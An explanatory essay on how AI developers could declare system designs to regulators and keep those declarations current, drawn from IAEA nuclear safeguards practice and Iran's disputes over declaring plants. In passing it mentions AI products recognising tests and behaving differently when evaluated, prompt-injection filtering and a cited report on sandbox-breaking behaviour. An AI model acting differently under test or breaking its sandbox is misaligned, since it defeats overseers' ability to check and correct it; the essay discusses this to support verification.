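# Declaring the design of AI systems before deployment, verifying it and keeping it current

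## What it means to declare an AI system's design

In a design declaration, a developer tells an authority how it built an AI system, what the system is for and how it may change. The authority might be a national regulator, a certification body or an international inspectorate. It usually wants the declaration before the system goes into use, while there is still time to object. Governments have described their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for decades, and manufacturers have long described cars, aircraft and medical devices to the agencies that approve them. The practice is new for AI, and keeping a declaration accurate is harder for an AI system than for a reactor because the developer can change the system in an afternoon.

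### What counts as the architecture

In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the structure of the neural network, including how many layers of artificial neurons it has and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network produces from a given input. Developers also choose the numerical format in which the weights are stored. A less precise format saves memory but can change the answers somewhat. The network structure, the trained weights and their format together make up the *model layer*.

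An authority needs "architecture" in a wider sense. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the part of the EU's AI Act that lists the contents of technical documentation, treats it as a matter of how software components "build on or feed into each other". A deployed assistant has many such components. When someone types in a question, an input filter checks the text for banned topics, personal data or attempts to insert instructions before it reaches the model. A router may choose which of several models will answer. Other software adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that outranks whatever the user types. In an example from *Prompt Governance?* (2026), the standing instructions rule out content about real public figures, so the model should refuse a user who wants a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A retrieval component may look up documents and add passages from them to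 the question. The model may call tools to search the web, run code or send an email. Finally, an output filter classifies the answer before the user gets it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved sources.

All these surrounding components make up the *system layer*. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also includes the inference budget, which is how much computation the model may use for an answer.

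A declaration confined to the model layer would miss important differences between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. It would describe them identically because they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards rely on classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they block a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist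 using Fable may therefore get an answer from a model that the declaration doesn't cover.

The effect can be very large on the requests it touches. For an earlier pair of models with the same weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tests. It also said Mythos had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. However, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model.

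Filters are an obvious case. The harness, which is the software that feeds a model its prompts, runs its tools and manages its working context, can also change how well the model does its job. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from a small set of software-repair tasks on which a change of harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), however, found real differences only in particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the difference varied by model. It also cites an experiment in which a single harness went from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter to the benchmark replaced a minimal one, so some of the big gaps probably come from how the harness was connected to the benchmark. But that connection is part of the system too, and if the effect depends on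 the pairing, nobody can predict how a combination will behave from a description of the model alone.

Much AI regulation applies to the model, on the assumption that what a system can do depends mainly on the data and computing power used in training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this assumption is weakening. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They concede that most products built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capabilities, and they would keep model-level rules and add to them. The same approach seems right for declarations. The weights limit what any surrounding software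 can achieve, so a declaration should cover both the weights and the system layer.

### Design, purpose, capabilities and expected changes

A developer can declare four kinds of things about a system. Distinguishing them is useful because an authority has to check each one differently. *Annex IV* covers all four.

A system's design is a matter of fact, so an inspector with enough access can check whether the weights on the server are the ones in the declaration. Its purpose is an intention about who will use the system, on whom and for what. Nothing in the software guarantees that people will use the system as intended, and an inspector learns about its purpose mostly by watching what they do with it.

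Capabilities are harder to specify than either. *Annex IV* requires accuracy figures, including figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider means the system to be used, but these are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Specifying capabilities is even harder for general-purpose models, because outsiders may find a better harness than the developer did, or combine the model with restricted data the developer never had. Goemans and colleagues note that developers are moving from asking what a model can do at its limit to asking what a given actor, with given resources, could get out of it in a given time. A tester could at least try to refute a capability declaration in that form.

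Nobody can verify expected changes on the day of filing, because they have not happened yet. *Annex IV* has an entry for "pre-determined changes" to the system and its performance. An authority can later compare such an entry with what the developer did.

### Declarations and public model cards

AI developers already publish documents that are a bit like declarations. A model card summarises a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card does much the same for a model together with its safeguards. Developers write these documents for the public and decide what to include unless a law specifies it, so coverage is patchy. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documents on 30 AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools and limited supervision. They found agent-specific system cards for four agents and no internal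 safety results for 25. Few of the existing evaluations tested the whole agent rather than the underlying model.

The authority sets the questions in a declaration, and a developer who skips one breaks a rule. A declaration can also contain material that no company would publish. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "declare" to mean confidential self-reporting, which would cover model weights, training and usage data, and training code. Special hardware would let an inspector run agreed tests on this material without taking any of it away. *Annex IV* calls for much less, namely descriptions and test records. Outside researchers can scrutinize a published system card, and a few regularly do, but they can't check a confidential declaration for mistakes, so the authority has to do that itself.

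### Correct, complete and up to date

A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it includes everything the developer had to declare. Nuclear inspectors learned to treat these as separate problems. For years they concentrated on material at the sites that governments had declared, and then they discovered undeclared material and activities elsewhere. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness (IAEA, 2022).

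Completeness is harder to check than correctness. To test correctness, an inspector can load the weights and compare them with the declared ones, read the system prompt, and try each tool. To test completeness, the inspector has to establish that nothing was left out, which requires some limit on where undeclared items could be. For large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues propose using the chips as that limit. If inspectors can account for how every known cluster of AI chips is used, and can satisfy themselves that there are no hidden clusters, they can rule out a large undeclared training run. Testing a company's public products would not be enough, because it would reveal nothing about systems the company runs in private, and a dishonest company might recognise the tests and make its products behave differently during them.

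Strong checks on correctness do not make up for weak checks on completeness. A developer who wants to hide something will pick the route with the smallest chance of detection, so if the separate checks catch violations with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of catching a determined cheat is roughly $\min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false entries but only 20% of omissions (invented numbers). They would then catch about 20% of determined cheats, and raising the 90% to 99% would not change that. Baker and colleagues caution that a cheat might also combine small violations of several kinds. Even after decades of practice, the IAEA offers "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is not possible.

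Many omissions are innocent. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on HubSpot's Breeze platform as joint products of the platform and the customer, neither of whom has a full view of the other's part. Whichever of them fills in the form will leave gaps. It also matters what the form covers, because a declaration can only be complete relative to a duty to declare. The IAEA, for example, calls material undeclared only if a state was obliged to declare it and did not.

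A declaration can be false or incomplete on the day the developer files it, or it can go out of date later. *Drift* is a growing difference, intended or not, between the system as declared and the system as built or run. It can happen in either layer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a documented swap in which gemini-3.8-flash replaced gemini-3.7-flash under the same identifier, so a declaration giving only the identifier would not have shown the change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far Grok 4 would validate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, twice, two weeks apart. On the website, the average score rose from 33 to 71 without any documented version change. Through the programming interface, it stayed at 24.8, which suggests a silent update, undisclosed to users, in the website's system layer.

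Most drift is probably more routine than that. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a count cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and most of the changes are to prompts, tools and the handling of context. Requiring a new declaration for every release would overwhelm the authority with paperwork, so somebody has to decide which changes require one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) proposes treating system prompts as versioned, auditable documents, with a record of what changed, when, why and by whom. An inspector could then at least trace the changes from the declared prompt to the current one.

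A truthful, complete and current declaration may still describe a system that breaks the rules. In that case the declaration has served its purpose, and the problem the authority must address is the system's violation of the rules.

### An assistant for benefit claims

Take an invented case. A city benefits office wants an assistant to handle claims for housing support. It buys access to a model from a supplier and builds the rest itself. The model comes as a *snapshot*, one fixed version, as opposed to a product name that can point to different versions over time. In January, before switching the assistant on, the office files this declaration with a regulator:

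| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The supplier's version of 14 November, with weights in 8-bit format |
| System prompt | Version 6, full text attached. Main instructions: explain the rules, ask for missing documents, never tell a claimant that a claim has succeeded or failed |
| Tools | Search the claim file (read only); draft a letter for a caseworker to send |
| Data sources | The housing benefit regulations, the office's guidance manual, the claimant's own file |
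| Intended use | Helping caseworkers prepare decisions on housing benefit claims. A caseworker makes every decision |
| Permitted changes | Updates to the regulations and the manual; corrections to letter templates. Anything else needs a new declaration first |

The office attaches its test results separately, as evidence of what the assistant can do. In this example, every row is true and nothing is missing in January.

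In the spring the supplier retires the snapshot and the office moves to new weights. The prompt, tools and purpose stay the same, and the assistant may well get better at its work, but the test results on file are for a model the office no longer runs.

In the summer the office adds a tool that lets the assistant make payments, but the weights do not change. A mistake that used to end up in a draft letter, where a caseworker could catch it, can now send money to the wrong person.

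In the autumn the fraud team hears good things about the assistant and starts using it in investigations, asking which claimants look suspicious. The team only has to log in, so nobody changes the code or the prompt.

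## How nuclear plant designs are declared and checked

Nuclear plants also change after a government has described them. Operators replace equipment, add production lines and find new uses for old buildings. The IAEA has tracked such changes since the 1970s as part of *safeguards*, its checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each signs an agreement with the IAEA, nearly always based on the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

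A large plant may handle tonnes of plutonium, but the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as a *significant quantity*, meaning that it might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors learn from the design declaration where in the plant the material can be, how it moves and where they can measure it. Without this information, they have little hope of noticing that 8 kilograms have gone missing.

### The questionnaire

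A state declares a plant on a *design information questionnaire* (DIQ), for which the IAEA has standard forms for different types of plant. Under the model agreement, the state must identify the plant and give its general character, purpose, capacity and location. It must also describe the plant's layout, including the form and flow of the nuclear material, and any features that affect accounting for the material, containing it or monitoring it. The state must also explain how the operator measures the flow of material and takes inventory.

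The operator writes most of the design information. British operators send theirs to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which reviews it and reports to the IAEA. The UK government's draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) included the detailed questions for plants that make reactor fuel. The operator of such a plant supplies drawings that show the fences, the storage areas and the routes that material follows. It gives the design capacity in tonnes a year and, separately, the throughput it expects. It describes every stream of scrap and waste. It also marks where material can stay behind in pipes, filters and machinery. This material is called *hold-up* and is hard to measure.

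The model agreement restricts the IAEA to the minimum information it needs for safeguards. If a state considers some of its design information particularly sensitive, it can insist that inspectors read it on the state's own premises. The documents never have to leave the country, as long as inspectors can examine them again later.

### From the form to the plant

IAEA staff begin with a desk check of the form, called the *design information examination*, to establish whether the state has supplied everything they need to plan safeguards for that plant. They can easily notice a missing drawing because the form has a place for it, but a room that the operator left off every drawing is much harder to notice from a desk.

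During the examination, the staff also draw up an *essential equipment list*. It covers the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs to run and that could affect what it does, its capacity and how much material it holds. At a fuel factory, the list would presumably include the furnaces that bake uranium powder into pellets. The list gives later inspectors a manageable set of things to check. If an operator says that a plant has shut down but the essential equipment is all in place and still warm, the inspectors know what to ask about.

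Inspectors then visit the plant for *design information verification* (DIV). On the first visit, they confirm that a newly built plant matches the state's declaration. They return periodically to confirm that the information is still valid and that the safeguards they based on it still make sense. The IAEA keeps the right to make these visits until it has verified that the plant is decommissioned. For that, the operator has to shut the plant down, take away the nuclear material, and remove or disable the equipment essential to the plant's use.

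### What inspectors use the design for

The most basic use is in accounting. Inspectors divide a plant into *material balance areas*, each with boundaries where someone can measure everything that goes in or out. At intervals the operator takes stock, and the inspectors calculate

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because all measurements have errors and some material is stuck in the pipes. The inspectors want to know whether it is larger than those errors can explain, so they use the design information to choose suitable boundaries and *key measurement points*. If they draw a boundary around a tank that nobody can measure accurately, they will learn little from the balance.

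The design information also affects where inspectors can go. On routine inspections they have access only to the operator's records and to agreed *strategic points*. The IAEA selects these points from the design information and settles them with the state in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed supplement to the safeguards agreement. Leaving a pipe off the drawings therefore hides it and also makes inspectors less likely to go near it, because the IAEA will not know to put a strategic point there.

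A plant's design even affects how often inspectors can visit. The IAEA limits routine inspection at each plant to a maximum number of person-days. A person-day is up to eight hours on site for one inspector. The maximum depends on $L$, which is the largest of the plant's stock of nuclear material, its yearly throughput and the most it could produce in a year. $L$ is measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, the fraction of the uranium made up of fissile isotopes, mainly uranium-235.

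| Type of plant | Ceiling on routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with $L$ below 5 | One inspection |
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days |
| Plants with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | $30\sqrt{L}$ person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| All others | $100 + 0.4L$ person-days |

A hypothetical fuel factory that can process 1,000 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4% has an $L$ of $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.04^2 = 1{,}600$, so inspectors may spend up to 740 person-days a year there. If the operator declared only half that capacity and the inspectors believed it, the limit would fall to 420 person-days. An operator with something to hide therefore has a reason to understate the plant's capacity, and checking it is one of the more important jobs on a DIV visit.

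Capacity also matters because a plant that could make far more than its operator plans to make has room for unreported production. IAEA staff consider such possibilities for the country as a whole in *acquisition path analysis*, where they list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable material, without judging whether it wants to. In one IAEA example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it in secret at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared site. Design information can help inspectors with the first two steps but not the third.

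### Which changes need a new declaration

Under the model agreement, a state must send design information about a modification relevant to safeguards early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures. Current practice is a little broader. A state submits an updated DIQ for any such planned modification and also for a significant change in the plant's design or operating practices, so an operator can have to provide an update without having installed anything. The IAEA must re-examine the information when operating conditions change, when safeguards technology improves or when experience shows that the existing checks aren't working well.

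"Relevant" and "significant" leave a lot to judgment, so a legislator who wants a firmer rule can list the changes that count, as the UK government did in its draft. A plant would become a "repurposed facility" if a change in its design information altered its purpose or type, the category of nuclear material in it, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. Purpose is one of the entries on the questionnaire, so new work in an unchanged building could trigger the duty. A rule of this kind would have applied when the fraud team began using the benefits office's assistant, even though the team did not change the software.

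The operator of a repurposed plant would have had to declare preliminary information as soon as it decided on the change, the final design at least 200 days before conversion work started, and the plant as built at least 200 days before nuclear material arrived. It would have had 15 days to report any other change in the design information.

Several operators asked what repurposing meant, particularly since failing to declare it would be an offence. Others objected to the 15-day deadline because their internal approvals take time and some changes come up at short notice. In its response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), the UK government extended the ordinary deadline to 23 days, which leaves ONR a working week to review the form before the UK's own 30-day deadline with the IAEA. It also adopted ONR's interpretation of repurposing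 as a change in the type of facility, such as a fuel factory that becomes a store, or a store that becomes a waste-processing plant. The amended regulations came into effect in July 2026, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026).

The narrower interpretation is easier to apply, since an operator will know whether its factory has become a warehouse. But under it, a fuel plant that doubled its capacity and went on making fuel would not have changed type, so it would no longer have to submit the early, three-stage declaration. It would report the change under the ordinary rule, after making it. For the reasons in the table above, the doubling could easily matter more to inspectors than the conversion of a store.

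The government is also giving British operators three years to switch from a national questionnaire to the IAEA's Design Information Questionnaire (DIQ). Plants that have not changed anything must still submit a DIQ by the end of that period, unless they submitted one in the previous two years.

### Why the deadline moved to the decision to build

The model agreement requires a state to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline, which was originally 180 days before the material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors replaced this with *modified Code 3.1*. A state now has to provide early design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. It then provides more detail during preliminary design, construction and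 commissioning.

The change came soon after inspectors discovered, in 1991, that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. Under the old deadline, a state could spend years secretly building an enrichment plant without breaking the rules, provided that it filed the form about six months before the uranium arrived. A satellite photograph of the building site did not prove a violation, because the state could say that it planned to declare the plant later. Under the modified rule, an undeclared plant is a violation even while it is under construction, so other governments can act before it has produced anything.

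The old deadline also caused a practical problem, because the building was already up by the time the form arrived. With 180 days' notice, an inspectorate could ask for a camera to be installed but could hardly ask for the building to be redesigned. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* lists avoiding expensive retrofits and making safeguards work better as the two main aims of considering safeguards during design.

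The IAEA introduced the modified rule through an exchange of letters with each state, because the Board's approval did not automatically bind every country. This later became important in the IAEA's dispute with Iran.

### Rokkasho

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, shows how much work it can take to safeguard a difficult plant. It dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) describes it as the first commercial-scale plant of this type in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In the late 1980s, the IAEA, the operator and the Japanese authorities began working out how to safeguard it, alongside its design and construction.

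Ordinary accounting would not have been enough for a plant of this size. If, for example, the plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the overall measurement error is 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Someone could take enough for a bomb and the yearly balance would look normal. The plant is also hard to inspect, because the plutonium moves as a liquid through pipes behind heavy shielding. An inspector has to compare the pipes with the drawings before the first spent fuel goes through, because radiation then keeps people out of many of the rooms.

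The partners therefore developed a system specifically for Rokkasho, with Japanese research support. It includes monitoring and sampling equipment that works without an inspector present. The IAEA has sole use of some of the equipment and shares some with others. Sharing saves space and money, but inspectors then rely on instruments that other people handle, so they need a way to make sure that nobody has altered the readings.

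Even with automatic equipment, the number of inspectors can be large. For the invented plant with 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, the formula gives a ceiling of $30\sqrt{8{,}000}$, or about 2,700 person-days a year, enough for seven inspectors on site every day. This is a legal maximum, not a record of how much time IAEA inspectors have spent at Rokkasho, but it suggests the scale of inspection the drafters of the model agreement had in mind.

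Canada's CANDU reactors, like Rokkasho, were designed with inspection in mind. They are refuelled while running, so inspectors have no refuelling shutdown in which to look into the core. From the late 1970s, Canadian researchers helped develop monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters for the fuel bundles, and these became part of the reactor's standard design. Whitlock argues that planning for inspection early saves everyone money, since a wall bracket or a cable duct is much cheaper to add to a drawing than to a finished building. That is very plausible, although Whitlock works for the IAEA and puts no figure on the savings. Such planning is voluntary, even though declaring the design is compulsory.

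### Resende

A state may accept inspection in general and still refuse to let inspectors see a particular machine, as Brazil did in 2004. It was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and had put up panels that hid its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. Brazil said it had developed valuable technology of its own and did not want outsiders to copy it. The IAEA wanted to see enough to be sure that Brazil was not diverting uranium.

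Both had a case. The model agreement obliges the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and it lets a state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves that step. If the figures agree, they do not need to know how the machinery inside works.

But treating equipment as a closed box works only if nothing can enter or leave it unmeasured. At an enrichment plant, an extra pipe could feed in undeclared uranium or draw off uranium at a higher enrichment than the operator declared. Either flow would bypass the measurement points, so the material accounts would still balance. To rule this out, inspectors have to see all the pipe connections, but not the centrifuge rotors.

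The two sides settled along these lines towards the end of the year. Inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. This seems a reasonable bargain, because it protected most of the secrets while letting inspectors see the plumbing, where most cheating could take place. But inspectors who can't examine the centrifuges have a harder time judging how much the plant could produce at full capacity, so they depend more on measuring what it does produce.

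The IAEA has a more general arrangement for centrifuge plants that declare an enrichment level of 5% or less. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times. They look around, measure radiation, check seals and take samples of nuclear material and of the surroundings. The IAEA designed these visits, together with its work elsewhere in the plant, to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, including uranium enriched beyond the declared level, without revealing the technology. Environmental samples are particularly useful because a swab from a surface can pick up traces of highly enriched uranium without showing the inspector how the centrifuge works.

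### Plants that nobody declared

All the steps so far start from a form filed by the state, so they cannot reveal a plant the state never declared. During DIV, inspectors do look for rooms and equipment missing from the declared design, but only at the plant the form describes.

The IAEA's comprehensive agreements cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Under the IAEA's model text, it can also ask for a *special inspection*, with access to additional places, if it considers the state's information inadequate. However, this is a slow and confrontational way to find out what is in a building, because the IAEA must consult the state first and needs its agreement to enter those places. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board, which may call on the state to act without delay if the matter is essential and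 urgent.

The *Additional Protocol*, which the IAEA adopted in model form in 1997, made such access more routine. A state that accepts it has to report on much more than its nuclear material, including the buildings on its nuclear sites and the factories that make centrifuge parts, even if those factories never handle uranium. This gives inspectors more chances to notice inconsistencies. For example, a country that makes rotors for 5,000 centrifuges but has declared a plant with only 1,000 will have to account for the other 4,000.

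Inspectors also gain *complementary access*, which lets them go to any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activity, and to other places to resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's reports. They normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at the site for an inspection or a DIV visit, they can ask for access to another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. That leaves little time to move equipment out or repaint a room. The state can ask for *managed access* to shield commercial secrets, much as Brazil did at Resende, but this must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

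The protocol limits where inspectors can go. The IAEA may not check the additional reports "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose where to look and give its reasons in writing. The Board must approve the method before the IAEA can take environmental samples across a whole region to look for traces of a hidden plant. For a site that appears in no report, inspectors still need a lead, such as a satellite image or an import record that does not match the declared plants.

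A country must agree to the protocol separately, and can have a comprehensive safeguards agreement without it. The IAEA draws its *broader conclusion*, that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for countries with both agreements in force. It first did so in 1999. A country that receives this conclusion may have fewer routine checks at some of its declared plants, because material diverted from one of them would have to be taken to an undeclared site, and the IAEA has found no sign of one.

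## Iran's dispute over when and what to declare

Iran has twice stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule that it must declare a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Its dispute with the IAEA is partly about that deadline. But inspectors have also met two problems that an earlier deadline for new plants does not address. They have found a declared plant operating in a way Iran had not declared, and since June 2025 they have been unable to enter any of Iran's enrichment plants.

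### Natanz and the first suspension

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. It was an enrichment plant, with underground halls big enough for about 50,000 centrifuges. IAEA officials first saw it in February 2003.

Building the plant in secret did not clearly break the rules. Iran was still under the original deadline, which required it to declare the design 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived. (Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in other ways, including by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which it later admitted.) In the same month as the visit, Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in an exchange of letters with the IAEA.

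The arrangement lasted four years. In March 2007 the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium. Within days, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified rule and going back to the 180-day deadline.

### The plant inside a mountain

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for years. The plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near Qom, and Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. When inspectors visited in October, the plant had no centrifuges yet, and the building matched the design information Iran had by then supplied.

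Iran's declaration was therefore accurate, and it was early under the old deadline. It was about two years late under the modified rule, because Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, a few months after the suspension. However, several sources had told the IAEA that design work began in 2006, when Iran was still supposed to be applying the modified rule. If they were right, the suspension would not excuse the delay.

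Iran also changed Fordow's declared purpose. In the first questionnaire, Iran said it would enrich uranium to 5% there. By 2011 it had filed revisions that added research and then enrichment to 20%.

### Whether Iran could suspend the rule

In 2007 Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule, so the government was free to return to the old one. Since 2021 it has mainly argued that the rule was voluntary.

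The second argument depends on the nuclear deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits and extra monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. As part of the deal, Iran agreed to apply modified Code 3.1 again. The United States pulled out in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stopped applying the rule on 23 February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed. The day before, its atomic energy organisation said that access under the deal and the Additional Protocol would end but Iran's safeguards commitments would continue, according to IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021). Iran and the IAEA therefore agreed that these commitments still applied, but disagreed about whether they included modified Code 3.1.

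Iran made its fullest statement of the case in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025), from its Permanent Mission in Vienna. There it classed the rule with the voluntary measures tied to the deal, and said that two paragraphs of the deal entitled it to stop such measures once the other parties had broken their promises.

The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted the rule in 2003, long before there was a deal. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also cites Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which the Subsidiary Arrangements can change only if both sides agree. In 2023, the IAEA pointed out that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending those arrangements.

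The IAEA has the better argument. The 2015 deal could repeat an existing obligation, but it is hard to see how the deal's collapse could cancel that obligation. Iran's argument about ratification is a little stronger, because it at least concerns what happened in 2003. But the IAEA introduced the modified rule in other countries through similar letters, and those letters would have little force if a government could withdraw its acceptance four years later because its legislature had not voted on it.

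It is less clear how serious the breach was. In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's return to the old deadline was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but he found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement only requires design information "as early as possible", and for many years the IAEA had accepted 180 days as early enough.

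The Security Council gave the rule another legal basis in 2010, when it ordered Iran to apply it. That order ended under the 2015 deal. The IAEA's Board treats the order as back in force since September 2025, while Iran considers its return void. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution the Board adopted on 10 June, stresses that Iran is legally obliged to implement the modified rule. Twenty-one members voted for the resolution, three against, and ten abstained.

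The IAEA has been learning about new Iranian reactors from public announcements. In 2023 the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation carried news of sites for new reactors, and the organisation's head said excavation for one of them would start within days. The IAEA has received no early design information for any of the reactors Iran has announced.

Iran is digging a complex into a granite mountain known as Pickaxe. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, could not tell whether Iran meant it for assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium or something else, Iran International reported in September 2026. If it is an enrichment plant, the declaration is overdue under the modified rule but perhaps not under the old one.

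### An undeclared change at Fordow

The clearest case of a plant departing from its declared design came in January 2023, again at Fordow. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many with pipes to form a *cascade*, in which gas passes from one stage to the next. Two of Fordow's cascades, each with 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, had been running separately. In November 2022 Iran updated its questionnaire to say that they could now run as a connected pair, taking in uranium enriched to 5% and producing uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors visited on 22 November and confirmed that Iran was using the cascades this way.

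According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January, and later that day Iran changed how the two cascades were connected. When inspectors returned on 21 January, again without notice, they found the connections "substantially different" from those Iran had declared.

The cascades were still enriching uranium from 5% to 60%, so an inspector who checked only the machines and their declared input and output might have missed the change. An AI developer could similarly keep every declared component and still change the system by passing requests between the components in a different order.

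On 23 January the IAEA told Iran in a letter that it should have declared the change before making it. Two days later Iran produced an updated questionnaire, and inspectors verified the plant again. The IAEA also began inspecting Fordow more often and more intensively.

Iran denied doing anything undeclared. A foreign ministry spokesman said that the November questionnaire had specified "all the modes of enrichment", according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*. The IAEA knew that one of the cascades had modified pipes, which made its configuration easier to change. But knowing that an operator can reconfigure a machine is different from knowing how the operator is running it today, and the IAEA wants to hear about each new mode of operation in advance. Iran's denial is also hard to reconcile with the updated questionnaire it filed four days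 after the inspectors noticed, though Iran may have filed the update just to end the argument.

Inspectors had also taken environmental samples, which contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran had declared enrichment to 60%, and weapons designers generally want about 90%. The particles show that some uranium reached 83.7%, but not how much or for how long.

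Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations, which it said could have happened while it was starting up 60% production or replacing a feed cylinder. The IAEA later judged Iran's information "not inconsistent" with this explanation, as France, Germany and Britain noted in the UK government's *Safeguards agreement with Iran*. This judgment did not confirm Iran's account, and a brief, deliberate test might have left similar traces.

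Some gaps in a declaration can be found without an inspection. In the same month as the Fordow update, Iran filed an updated questionnaire for Natanz, where it planned to bring another building into use with eight "enrichment units". The IAEA (2022) found on a first reading that the update added nothing about the number and type of machines.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations, and did not depend on modified Code 3.1. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the site was already built, so the declaration was late under modified Code 3.1.

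The IAEA immediately asked to examine the design and visit the plant, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But on 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA cancelled the visit, stopped its other checks in Iran and then withdrew all its inspectors.

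By late February 2026, inspectors had regained some access. They had made at least one visit to each declared plant that the bombing had not affected, except one in the early stages of construction. They had not entered any of the bombed plants or the new plant at Isfahan.

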